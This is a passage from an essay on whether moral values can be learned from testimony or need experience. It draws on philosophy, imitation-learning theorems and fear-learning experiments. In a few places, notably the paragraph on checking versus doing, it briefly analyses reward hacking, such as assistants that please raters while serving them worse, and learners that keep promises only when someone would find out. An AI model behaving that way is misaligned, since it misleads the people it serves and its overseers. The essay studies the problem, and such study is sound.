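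Practice does seem to matter for resisting temptation. Aristotle says that people become brave by acting in dangerous situations and getting used to feeling fear or confidence in them. He also says that abstaining from pleasures makes people temperate, which in turn makes abstaining easier. Tom practises resisting temptation when he turns down a good party, whereas Nora feels little or no temptation when she reads about a character doing the same. This is the best part of the argument from practice. It is also a psychological claim that experiments could test, and it assumes a learner with appetites and fears to master.

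John Stuart Mill's account of his own education is the best reply to Burnyeat's claim that the right feelings come from practice. In *Autobiography*, Mill recalls that at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about at once, and realised that he wouldn't. He firmly believed that sympathy with other people was among the greatest sources of happiness, but knowing this "did not give me the feeling". Burnyeat could agree with this much, but Mill thought the problem was his teachers' excessive reliance on praise and blame, reward and punishment, rather than a lack of consequences. These methods had tied pleasures and pains to things they have no natural connection with, and his habit of analysing everything had then worn those ties away.

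Some months into his depression, Mill read the passage in the French writer Marmontel's memoirs where Marmontel's father dies and the boy resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and from then on he slowly recovered. Wordsworth's poems helped him later. This is one man's recollection, and reading did not always help, since his favourite books had not moved him that winter and Byron did him no good. He thought Marmontel had shown him he could still feel, which suggests that he already had the capacity. Still, a written account of somebody else's loss moved him when years of reward and punishment had left him with no desire for the ends he was trained to serve.

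### Acquaintance

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees a red tomato. Jackson thought she would obviously learn something new. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that the argument is aimed at physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. If Mary knew all the physical truths and still had something to learn, then some truths are not physical.

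The moral version can leave physicalism alone. Imagine a second Mary who has never been in pain, frightened, lonely or let down. She has read all the medical textbooks and also all the memoirs, so she knows what people say about their suffering as well as what happens in their bodies. The argument about her goes like this:

1. Suffering is bad at least partly because of how it feels.
2. No description can convey how it feels to someone who has never felt anything like it.
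3. So Mary doesn't know part of what makes suffering bad.
4. To understand fully why cruelty is wrong, a person must know what makes suffering bad.
5. So Mary doesn't fully understand why cruelty is wrong.

*Metaethical Experientialism* observes that nearly everyone thinks burning a hand or going through heartbreak is bad, and that at least some of the badness lies in how it feels. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, defends a similar conclusion with what he calls the normative knowledge argument. He argues that a person who feels pain for the first time learns something about why it is bad, as well as what it is like.

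The second step is true of fewer learners than it might seem. *The problem with the knowledge argument* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2024) points out that if anyone could put the redness of red into words, Mary would have read the description and known what to expect. But Nora has been let down in small ways, and a good writer can use those to help her imagine something worse. Even people who have never felt physical pain have usually known fear or sadness. The argument fully applies only to a learner that has never felt anything, which may be true of a language model.

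#### Does Mary learn a fact?

The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied to Jackson that when Mary sees red, she learns no new fact but gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the colour. *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View* makes the related objection that Jackson's argument works only if he assumes that knowing what an experience is like falls outside physical knowledge.

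The ability reply may rescue physicalism, but it does much less to support the view that words can teach everything about morality. Suppose the second Mary burns her hand and learns no new fact about pain. She can now imagine what a burn victim is going through, and she may recognise that kind of distress more quickly. These gains could well be part of a moral disposition, and they matter just as much to how she treats people if we call them abilities.

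The first Mary could pick out ripe tomatoes from inside her room with an instrument that measures wavelengths. The second Mary could learn from her reading that people who go quiet after bad news often want company, and act on that as reliably as someone who has been through it. She would have difficulty with suffering that nobody had described, or whose signs she had never read about. In those cases, a person who can imagine being in the other's place has more to go on.

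Even learners with plenty of experience need testimony to find out how far it resembles other people's. In Nida-Rümelin's *What Mary Couldn't Know* (1995), Mary's gains include knowledge of what other people's visual experiences are like. Her counterpart, Marianna, first sees colours in a room full of arbitrarily coloured objects. Marianna then knows what blue looks like, but she can't tell which of the colours in front of her other people see when they look at the sky. A moral learner can be in the same position. Tom once waited an hour for a friend and didn't mind, so his own experience may mislead him about how a more anxious person feels when he is late, and he has to ask her to find out.

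#### Choices nobody can preview

L. A. Paul applies the same idea to life decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, and some also change what they care about. Having a first child usually does both. Paul argues that this makes trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells people to work out the expected value of each option:

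expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Here each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is how good that outcome would be for the person choosing. Would-be parents can look up the probabilities of sleepless nights or postnatal depression. According to Paul, they can't fill in v, because they don't know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change the preferences they would use to judge it. Paul suggests that people choose instead by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

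Others, including Elizabeth Harman, have replied that people can estimate v from the testimony of those who have had the experience. A friend who became a parent can say whether it was worth it, and her listener can act on this without knowing what it was like. People can also give being eaten by a shark a low value without having experienced it. Paul replies that other people's reports show how things turned out for them, and that someone who settles such a personal question by consulting the averages has stopped choosing from her own point of view.

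Paul's worry is reasonable for parenthood, where the chooser wants to know how her own life will go, but it has much less force when the question is how to treat others. If Nora wonders how bad it is to break a promise to a friend, she needs to know how bad it is for the friend, and the friend is a better source for that than Nora's own feelings. Other people's reactions vary, which makes their reports a poor guide to Nora's future, but she needs to know about that variety if she is going to make promises to many different people.

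Mill argues in *On Liberty* that nobody can realise the full meaning of many truths without personal experience. He describes people who have heard a proverb all their lives and grasp it only when some misfortune makes it real to them. But he adds that they would have understood much more of its meaning beforehand, and been far more deeply impressed by it, if they had been used to hearing people who understood it argue for and against it.

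### Testing values by living by them

A value can also be mistaken, and some philosophers think that people find this out by acting on it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defends letting people live as they like partly because he sees a need for "different experiments of living". People disagree about which ways of life are good, and Mill wants them to prove the worth of each in practice, provided they don't injure others.

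Mill says it would be absurd to live as though nobody had learned anything before. Customs are evidence of what experience has taught other people, so they have some claim to deference. But those people's experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, their conclusion may not suit a particular person. And someone who follows a good and suitable custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging or in desiring what is best. Mill compares the mental and moral faculties to muscles, which improve only with use.

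The point about muscles resembles what the pessimists say about deference, and Nora can meet it by arguing with what she reads. The other two points are about the quality of the evidence. She can partly make up for narrow experience by reading more widely. It is harder for her to learn from books whether a custom will suit her, particularly when the question is what would make her own life go well.

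*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats Mill's own life as an experiment in living. His father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that the good is pleasure and that only its quantity matters. At twenty Mill broke down, and Bentham's theory could neither explain why nor help him recover. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) reports Anderson's view that a conception of the good has to be personally compelling and has to make sense of the crises of the person who lives by it. Bentham's theory did neither for Mill, so his upbringing was evidence against it.

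This test relies on a first-person judgment, since only Mill could say whether the theory made sense of his life to him. But he could describe what happened, and readers of his *Autobiography* have been learning from his breakdown for a century and a half without having one themselves. They have to take his word for the cause, though. He blamed his education, while a reader might blame overwork.

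John Dewey gave the most general version of the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, which Anderson also wrote, sums up his idea of a value judgment as a prediction with the phrase "try it, you'll like it". On his account, people mostly act from habit. When a habit stops working, they define the problem, imagine possible solutions and their consequences, act on the one that looks best, and see whether they value the results as expected. For example, someone who loves ice cream finds that it gives her a stomach ache. She considers giving it up, taking pills, or buying a lactose-free kind. She chooses the lactose-free kind because she expects it to taste just as good and pills are a nuisance. If it tastes of chalk, she has to think again. In Dewey's view, arguments can make a value judgment plausible, but only practice can confirm it, and then only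 provisionally, because circumstances change.

Liking the result isn't enough by itself. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey distinguishes what is satisfying from what is satisfactory. Calling something satisfying describes how someone finds it at the time, while calling it satisfactory predicts that it will continue to serve once its conditions and consequences are known. If a man breaks a promise to a friend so he can go to a party, and the friend believes his excuse, he may find the evening very satisfying, but that doesn't make it satisfactory.

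Critics object that Dewey's test can only rank means, so it needs some fixed end to measure them against. Dewey replied that people also revise their ends when they learn what they must give up to reach them and what follows. This may not convince someone who is content to cheat. But Dewey wanted people to judge by the consequences for everyone, and when a wrong benefits the person who commits it, his own results are the most misleading evidence. A man who goes to a party after promising to help a friend move has a good time, but the friend knows what the broken promise did.

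The argument from testing therefore supports learning from consequences, but often these can be consequences that other people experienced. Scientists don't repeat every experiment they rely on. Robert Owen, who ran the cotton-mill village of New Lanark as a social experiment, wrote it up so that other communities could apply his principles without repeating his twenty years of work. Schliesser notes that Owen published neither his protocols nor his data, which makes it hard to judge how good his evidence was. Reports also come disproportionately from people with a reason to make them. These are good reasons to want many reports from different people, especially the people affected, and Nora's hundreds of stories come closer to that than Tom's handful of broken promises.

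Testimony can't generate the results it reports. If everyone learned as Nora does and nobody tried anything, there would be no new reports, and the existing ones would slowly go out of date. When people make a new kind of promise, for example, somebody has to find out what happens before others can learn it from testimony.

### Which kinds of match are at stake

If the argument from practice succeeded, Nora could still match Tom's judgments, but she would behave less well than he does in new or tempting situations. If she resembled Aristotle's patients, she would also behave less well in ordinary ones. Burnyeat would add that she can't fully understand the value of keeping her word until she has learned to enjoy doing so.

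If the argument from acquaintance is right, a learner who has never felt anything like a particular kind of suffering does not understand it as well as someone who has. The learner could still make the same judgments and act the same way in familiar cases, but might miss an unfamiliar kind of harm.

If values had to be tested in the learner's own life, Nora's judgments themselves would be in doubt, especially in circumstances her books don't cover. But if other people's results count as tests, the argument gives no reason to think she lacks any of the four, provided the reports are honest, varied and recent enough.

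## What learning theory proves about imitating and acting

The arguments for practice rest on examples and on how people seem to grow up. Computer scientists have proved theorems about a narrower question, which is how well a learner can do by copying a record of what someone else did, and what it gains by acting for itself. In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to copy, the learner trains on pairs of situations and an expert's actions, such as what a driver saw and how far she turned the wheel, until it can predict the action from the situation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with prompts as the situations and good responses as the actions.

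A record of this kind contains less information than most testimony. It shows what an honest person did, but not whether it was right or why they did it.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a learner copies a colleague who never lies. It does what she would do in 999 situations out of 1,000, and tells a small lie in the remaining one. Because she never had a lie to confess or cover up, the learner has no example of what to do next and may well lie again.

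Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let eₜ be the probability that the learner would choose differently from the expert at step t, in the situations the expert gets into, and let ε be the average of eₜ over all T steps. For an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation, the argument is short:

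1. Until it first chooses differently, the learner is in exactly the situations the expert would be in. So the probability that its first departure comes at step t is at most eₜ.
2. At worst, every step from then on costs 1, and no more than T steps remain.
3. A first departure at step t therefore adds at most eₜ × T to the expected cost.
4. Over all the steps, the eₜ add up to Tε, so the total extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

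With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10, so a learner that errs once in a thousand choices can lose an average of 10 steps out of 100. If its errors are spread evenly over the task, it loses at most about 5. It loses the full 10 when all the errors fall on the first step, because it then has a 10% chance of going wrong immediately and losing all 100 steps.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that lets the learner act and has the expert correct it. It first trains the learner on the expert's record. The learner then performs the task, and the expert names the action she would have taken in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds her answers to the data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the process. The data soon include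 situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to, such as having just told a lie.

Now suppose the learner errs at rate ε in the situations it gets itself into, and that one wrong choice adds at most u to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra loss is then at most uTε. If u = 1, the learner in the example loses at most 0.1 instead of 10.

The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because a learner's own situations may be harder than the expert's, and its error rate there may be higher than 0.001. The bound also depends heavily on u. If Tom forgets to ring a friend, an apology the next day puts it right, so u is small. If he forgets to fetch a neighbour's medicine, it may be too late for anyone to help. When a single mistake can spoil all 100 steps, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

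DAgger teaches through the expert's testimony rather than through consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that such methods neither need nor benefit from information about how bad the results of each action are, and they develop a version that does use it. The original learner is like Tom when his mother tells him what he should have done. The DAgger result is therefore good evidence that it helps to tell learners about their own mistakes, but it offers little evidence on whether they need to suffer the consequences.

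The learner may get some of the benefit without acting. The T² bound is so high because the record contains only the path of someone who made no mistakes. Nora's stories include many people who broke promises and then had to decide whether to admit it, so she has read about situations that a blameless person's record leaves out.

### When the gap closes and when it widens

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can do much better than these bounds suggest. A learner with an average error rate of 0.001 can still lose 10, but they found that a given number of demonstrations can produce a better learner than earlier analyses implied.

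Let n be the number of demonstrations, each T steps long, and let K be the logarithm of the number of ways of behaving the learner chooses between. When each step has its own reward or penalty, earlier analyses put the learner's extra loss at roughly T²K/n. Foster and colleagues reduced this to roughly TK/n for copying alone, a result that had seemed to require an expert the learner could keep consulting. With K = 1, T = 100 and n = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives 10 and the second gives 0.1.

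The improvement comes from training on the logarithmic loss, −log π, which SFT also uses. Minimising this loss fits the probability of whole demonstrations as well as separate steps. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task falls to roughly K/n, and a departure reduces total reward by at most T.

This result holds only if the learner uses the same machinery at every step, as a language model uses the same weights for every word. If it must learn a separate rule for each step, K grows with T and the T² factor returns. The expert's behaviour must also be among the behaviours the learner can produce, and the learner must see all the information the expert acts on. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can do better in general, even when every mistake is easy to repair. An expert who varies her choices in the same situation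 can bring back the T² factor, but interaction doesn't remove it then either.

Their experiments mostly agreed. They trained copiers to make a simulated stick figure walk and to play the Atari game BeamRider, and longer tasks did not make the copiers noticeably worse. Copiers that had to close a string of open brackets in the right order got worse as the strings grew, apparently because longer strings require a more complex expert.

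Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and they show how with cases they admit are somewhat contrived. In one, the expert's first move is too complicated to copy, but a wrong first move is easy to repair on the second. Similarly, someone might never learn to speak as tactfully as a friend does, but quickly learn to apologise for a tactless remark. In another case, the learner can identify the expert's policy by visiting a situation that the expert never enters. In the same way, a learner might tell Kant's two shopkeepers apart by finding out how each would act if tempted to cheat when no one was watching.

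The results are much worse for actions that can take any value. A word or a chess move comes from a fixed list, so a learner can match it exactly. A learner copying how a robot steers, or how hard a carer presses on a patient's arm, will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small errors can grow exponentially. The paper constructs tasks in which any learner with a simple, smooth policy can end up with an error when it acts that is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

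This happens even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own, because the learner doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose behavior keeps that world stable but would destabilize the other. The learner can't determine from the demonstrations which world it is in. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the trained imitators.

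The result also covers learners that know the reward for each recorded action but can't act during training, so rewards alone do not help. Knowing how actions affect the world would help, because the learner could then rule out behavior that makes the system unstable. A good enough description could in principle supply that knowledge. Simchowitz and colleagues also list remedies that use only imitation, such as committing to several actions at a time or using more varied demonstrations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both.

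Language models choose from a fixed list of words and use the same weights throughout, so they are closer to Foster's case. But a model may not be able to reproduce the judgement of the people it copies, and it may not see everything they saw.

### Copying the wrong cause

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a neural network that learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but it is useless on the road because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A network trained on video without the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

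The example is imaginary, but de Haan and colleagues cite a real one from a driving simulator. A copier that could see the car's recent positions predicted recorded driving better than one that couldn't. But when it drove in the simulator, it averaged 6.5 collisions against the other's 3.4, though the numbers varied widely. In their own experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games, de Haan and colleagues showed some learners the expert's previous action. These learners needed many more demonstrations to do as well as learners that didn't see it, or failed completely. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this habit of repeating the last action as a widespread form of causal confusion.

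A learner could make the same mistake about promises. Suppose it copies thousands of records of kept promises, and in every one the other person would have found out if the promise had been broken. That is quite likely, since people seldom record a promise that nobody was going to check. The records fit "keep your promises" and "keep your promises when someone will find out" equally well, and more records of the same kind won't separate the two rules. The learner will pass every test made from those records, but it may break a promise when nobody would find out.

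De Haan and colleagues solve the problem by training one network to act on any subset of the features it can see, then searching for the subset that guides the expert. They can search by asking the expert what she would do in well-chosen situations, or by letting the network act and adding up its reward. On two control tasks, letting the network act nearly closed the gap after a few dozen attempts, and it generally led to better results than asking the expert. On the Atari games, asking the expert didn't work at all. They think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for real reward.

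This is some of the best evidence in this literature for learning from consequences over learning from testimony. But the expert in these experiments could only name an action. Someone who kept a promise could also say "I'd have gone even if she had never found out", which would immediately eliminate one of the two rules.

Other methods avoid both asking and scoring. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies a task's starting situation and uses the results to hide misleading features from the learner. The remedy in *Fighting Copycat Agents* never requires the learner to act during training. Causal confusion is therefore a reason to change the data or the method, and having the learner act is only one way to do so.

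### Taking one's own word as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a different failure. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The learner studies records of an expert who always knew where the prize was, so the opened box contains the prize in every record. The learner then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, applies the pattern from the records to its own choice, and becomes certain that the prize is in box 1.

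In symbols, the records support

P(prize in box 1 | expert opened box 1) = 1.

For a choice that the learner made without knowing anything, the right figure is

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

The "do" marks an action that the learner produced, so the action is not evidence about anything that came before it. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects."

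A gambling task illustrates this. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert, who knows which is best, plays it on 60% of turns. A learner that treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them settled on a wrong machine in two of three sample runs. In one of those runs, it played the same bad machine on 19 of 20 turns, though it won only five times. When the learner learned only from the payouts, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

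A language model can do the same with its own sentences. Suppose it learned from transcripts of a counsellor who knew her clients' stories well, so when she told a client "you did nothing wrong", it was usually true. A stranger then mentions a quarrel with a friend, giving few details, and the model happens to produce the same sentence. If it treats the sentence as the counsellor's informed opinion, it will go on to explain what the friend did wrong, although it has learned nothing about the friend.

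More transcripts won't fix this flaw, even if they cover every possible conversation, because whoever wrote the counsellor's lines had more information than the model. Foster's guarantee doesn't apply, since it assumes the learner sees what the expert saw. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what she would have done. The procedure resembles DAgger, but it addresses a bias that remains however well the learner predicts the expert, whereas DAgger's advantage shrinks as those predictions improve.

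The problem is smaller when the learner can see most of what the expert knew. If the stranger tells the whole story of the quarrel, the model has little to make up. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions, meaning the facts the expert was acting on. People often include those facts when they explain what they did.

### Learning to experiment by reading

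Despite these failures, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a learner trained only on records can learn how to find out what causes what. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* asks whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook about other people's experiments, and its results are the strongest reply to the pessimistic ones.

Their first task has five variables, A to E, with causal links that change from one episode to the next. In the training records, an expert sets each variable in turn to see what happens. She then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses what she found to choose the best action. The learner trained only by copying her. D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but it had a strong effect on E in the tests. The learner found this link by experimenting and used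 it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than simple shortcuts did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant. The learner experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen the expert test. After training, it had to act to discover the links, because watching the variables was not enough to reveal them. But it had learned how to experiment during training, when it took no actions itself.

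Explanations could make up for defects in the records. In another task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and the rewarded object was always the odd one out in all three, so the records couldn't show which feature mattered. Some learners also had to predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature. Later, when each feature had a different odd one out, learners whose explanations mentioned shape chose by shape, and those whose explanations mentioned texture chose by texture. In the promise records, a sentence about why the person turned up could resolve the ambiguity in the same way.

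Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which two of the three features mattered, then a problem in which the third mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

Nora could learn a good deal this way. Books can teach her to ask people what upset them, to watch their faces, and to try a small change before a large one. She would then use other people's reactions to find out what a particular friend minds, even though she learned to look for those reactions only from books.

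The experiments used small artificial worlds where the learner could freely change any variable. But Nora can't break a promise just to find out how much it hurts. The records were also unusually helpful because they contained complete experiments and their results. Lampinen and colleagues still expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general.

### When checking is easier than doing

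RLHF is a form of online training, because the language model writes new responses and learns from the scores a reward model gives them. Developers could instead skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, which is called offline training. The reward model can't add information about people's preferences, because all of its information about them comes from the raters. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealised conditions both methods produce the same model. The conditions include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same preferences as the language model.

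In practice, online training usually wins. Swamy and colleagues compared it with offline training on writing summaries, using the same comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. Across different amounts of data, a judge preferred the online-trained model's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. In one of several tests of possible explanations, giving online training extra prompts barely improved the results, which counts against the idea that it wins just by having more examples.

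The remaining explanation is that checking can be easier than doing. For example, learning to check a route through a maze only requires recognising whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while learning to walk the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If the reward model can learn a simple check from the comparisons, RL only has to search among behaviours that do well on that check, whereas offline training has to find good behaviour among all the possibilities.

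This predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as doing. Swamy and colleagues first tested the prediction with two-word summaries, which are hardly more difficult to write than to judge, and online training gained only about one percentage point. They then scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with one particular person's summary, and online training gained nothing. A perfect checker would need to know that person's summary for every text, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The theory also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would settle what to do in every situation.

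Some moral conduct resembles the maze in being easier to judge than to carry out. Most people find it easier to recognise a hurtful letter of condolence than to write a good one, and easier to see that Tom has let his friend down than to keep Saturday free in a busy week. Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a greater advantage on tasks that need longer planning, so the advantage should be greater for keeping a difficult promise over several months than for making a single kind remark.

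Moral verdicts are more like the two-word summaries. A model that can recognise "wrong" as the correct verdict can also give that verdict, so RL should add little. The second test also has a moral counterpart. If right conduct followed no general principles and depended on a wise person's ruling in each case, a checker would have to know all the rulings, and anyone who knew them could follow them.

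A check also has to be correct, and a simple one may be simple because it leaves something out. A rater can easily see that an answer sounds kind and confident, but may not be able to see whether it is true. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants increasingly pleased their customers while serving them worse. RL finds whatever behavior the checker rewards, including behavior it rewards by mistake, which is how reward hacking arises. Moral conduct is therefore easier to check than to do only where the checker can see what matters, such as whether Tom turned up. His motives and any harm that appears years later are much harder to check.

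Even where RL has the advantage, the reason for it gives little support to the view that values must come from consequences. In the summary experiments, online training improved the model by making better use of the judgements raters had already given, with no new ones.

### The reward that the theorems take for granted

These results measure learners against a standard fixed in advance. In the theorems about copying, the standard is the expert's own performance, and Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert acts well. A learner that copies a liar perfectly therefore has a performance gap of zero.

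In most of these results, the learner sees only actions, scores or comparisons. Testimony can also include the expert's reasons, what she would have done after a mistake, and how other people would have reacted. Lampinen's experiments show that this extra information can make a large difference, but the bounds on copying do not cover learners that have it. The results also measure how learners act rather than their moral understanding, so a learner that matches every action for the wrong reasons counts as making no errors.

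People also disagree about what the moral reward should be. Swamy and colleagues point out that preferences pooled from different raters can form a cycle. Suppose three nurses rank three ways of answering a dying man's question: telling him everything, waiting until he asks again, and reassuring him. The first nurse ranks them in that order. The second prefers waiting, then reassuring, then telling, and the third prefers reassuring, then telling, then waiting. Two nurses prefer telling to waiting, two prefer waiting to reassuring, and two prefer reassuring to telling, so no set of scores can agree with all three majorities.

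A single learner can face the same difficulty. Anyone who wants to calculate the loss from Nora's mistakes must first decide whether breaking a promise to a dead man counts as a loss of 1 or 0, and the theories of promising she has read about conflict on this.

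## Experiments and case studies with people

Psychologists can teach the same thing to one group through words and to another through experience, then compare how they behave. They can also study people who have never had some experience, such as pain or sight, and know about it mostly from others. Much of this work isn't about morality, and none of the participants had learned their values in only one way. It can still show which parts of a disposition are easy to teach through words and which are not.

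### Fear learned from words

Fear is a convenient test because it can be measured in the body as well as through what people report. In *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces after Pavlovian, Observational, and Instructed Fear* (2004), Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of acquiring it. One group received a mild electric shock when they saw a face. A second group watched another person react to shocks that came with the face. The experimenters only told the third group that the face meant a shock. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, increased about equally in all three groups in response to the face.

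Olsson and Phelps also showed each face so briefly, before covering it with another picture, that participants could not consciously see it. People who had felt the shocks or watched someone else receive them still responded to the dangerous face, but people who had only been told about them did not. Being told about the shocks had produced as strong a bodily fear as feeling them, but only when people could recognise the face.

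This experiment tests the feeling part of a disposition, and the hidden faces come closest to showing whether a match holds in a new situation. If values work the same way, Nora might feel uneasy about letting a friend down only after recognising that she is about to break a promise, while Tom might feel uneasy sooner. This is an analogy, since nobody in the experiment had to treat another person well.

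Later studies have made researchers more doubtful that people can learn fear unconsciously. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) found that skin conductance reflected learning in the 16 participants who could say which cue came with a shock, but not in the 18 who couldn't. In the preregistered study *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning* (Pavlov, Menger and colleagues, 2026), words from one of two categories came before a loud noise. Brain responses that indicate learning appeared in the 50 participants who noticed the connection, but not in the 31 who didn't. However, in *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* (2025), participants who couldn't report the connection still distinguished the dangerous cue from the safe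 one, though less sharply than the others did.

These studies test whether people can learn a danger without knowing what predicts it. Olsson and Phelps's participants all knew what predicted the danger. They learned with faces they could see, and were then tested on whether they would respond when they couldn't tell which face was in front of them. *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* (2014) used a similar test and supports their result for direct experience. Its participants knew which kind of picture signalled danger, and many responded to hidden pictures that they couldn't identify. The researchers allow that the brain may have detected a cruder feature than the object itself. There is therefore reasonable support for the idea that fear learned from shocks can be triggered without recognition, but the contrast with fear learned from words depends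 heavily on one fairly old experiment.

Watching someone else get hurt falls somewhere between being told about a harm and suffering it, and two studies suggest how people learn from it. In *Observational learning of fear in real time procedure* (2020), 35 men each watched a friend receive shocks. Every observer sweated when his friend reacted. But when the observers later saw the cues themselves, only those who had worked out which one predicted the shock responded more to it than to the safe one. The observers reacted to their friends' distress, but needed knowledge to connect that feeling to the right cue. *Vicarious Fear Learning Depends on Empathic Appraisals and Trait Empathy* reports that observers who deliberately increased their empathy for the other person learned the most fear, especially if they were already empathetic people.

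Nora's books describe people's reactions but don't let her watch them. Kasran, Hughes and De Houwer (2022), in *Learning via instructions about observations*, tested whether reading about a reaction works as well as seeing it. In their first experiment, one group watched videos of a man who tasted two unfamiliar cookies and clearly liked one and disliked the other. A second group only read what his reactions would be, and a third read the description and then watched the videos. Participants said how much they expected to like the cookies and took a reaction-time test meant to measure more automatic preferences. Two more experiments, with 60 and 190 people, replaced the cookies with cues that made someone show distress, and measured fear.

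Across the four experiments, reading reliably changed people's responses, but the results were mixed on whether it changed them as much as watching did. Kasran and colleagues put the same information into the words and the videos, which earlier comparisons had not done. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a written account of someone's reaction can give readers some of that reaction, at least toward cookies and warning signals.

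Brain research gives one reason why testimony might not fully match experience. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, one picture came with a shock on 30% of trials, and the dangerous and safe pictures swapped roles three times. Some participants heard about each swap, and others had to discover it. The information changed how two brain regions learned from the shocks, but not how the amygdala, a small structure important for fear, learned from them. Part of the fear system may therefore keep learning from the shocks whatever people are told.

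Experience doesn't guarantee the feeling either, and can leave someone with only the kind of knowledge they could have gained by being told. SP, a woman with amygdala damage, received shocks along with a blue square. She quickly learned to expect a shock with the square and later explained this clearly. Her skin responded normally to the shocks but never to the square.

### How people weigh rare harms

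People who learn about a risk from experience often treat it differently from people who read about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed this with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, who chose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of them read a description of each gamble. The others saw two buttons and could click on each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before making one choice that counted. One pair of options was:

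- a certain loss of 3 points;
- a 10% chance of losing 32 points, and otherwise no loss.

The gamble, a 10% chance of losing 32, is slightly worse than the certain loss because its average loss is 3.2. Of the students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking.

The difference depends on how much weight, w, people give the 32-point loss. Suppose for simplicity that losing 32 points is 32 times as bad as losing one. Then the gamble is as bad as losing 32w points, which is worse than the certain loss of 3 points when w is more than 3/32, or about 9.4%. Someone who gives the 32-point loss its true weight of 10% should therefore slightly prefer the certain loss. Most readers chose as if w was above 9.4%, and most clickers chose as if it was below.

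Much of the reason is that the students took small samples. They typically clicked about seven times on each button, and seven clicks on this gamble have a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never showing the big loss. Nearly half the people who sample it that way will therefore think it never produces a loss. Across the six pairs of gambles, 78% of the people who learned by clicking saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. When the rare outcome was a bad one, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

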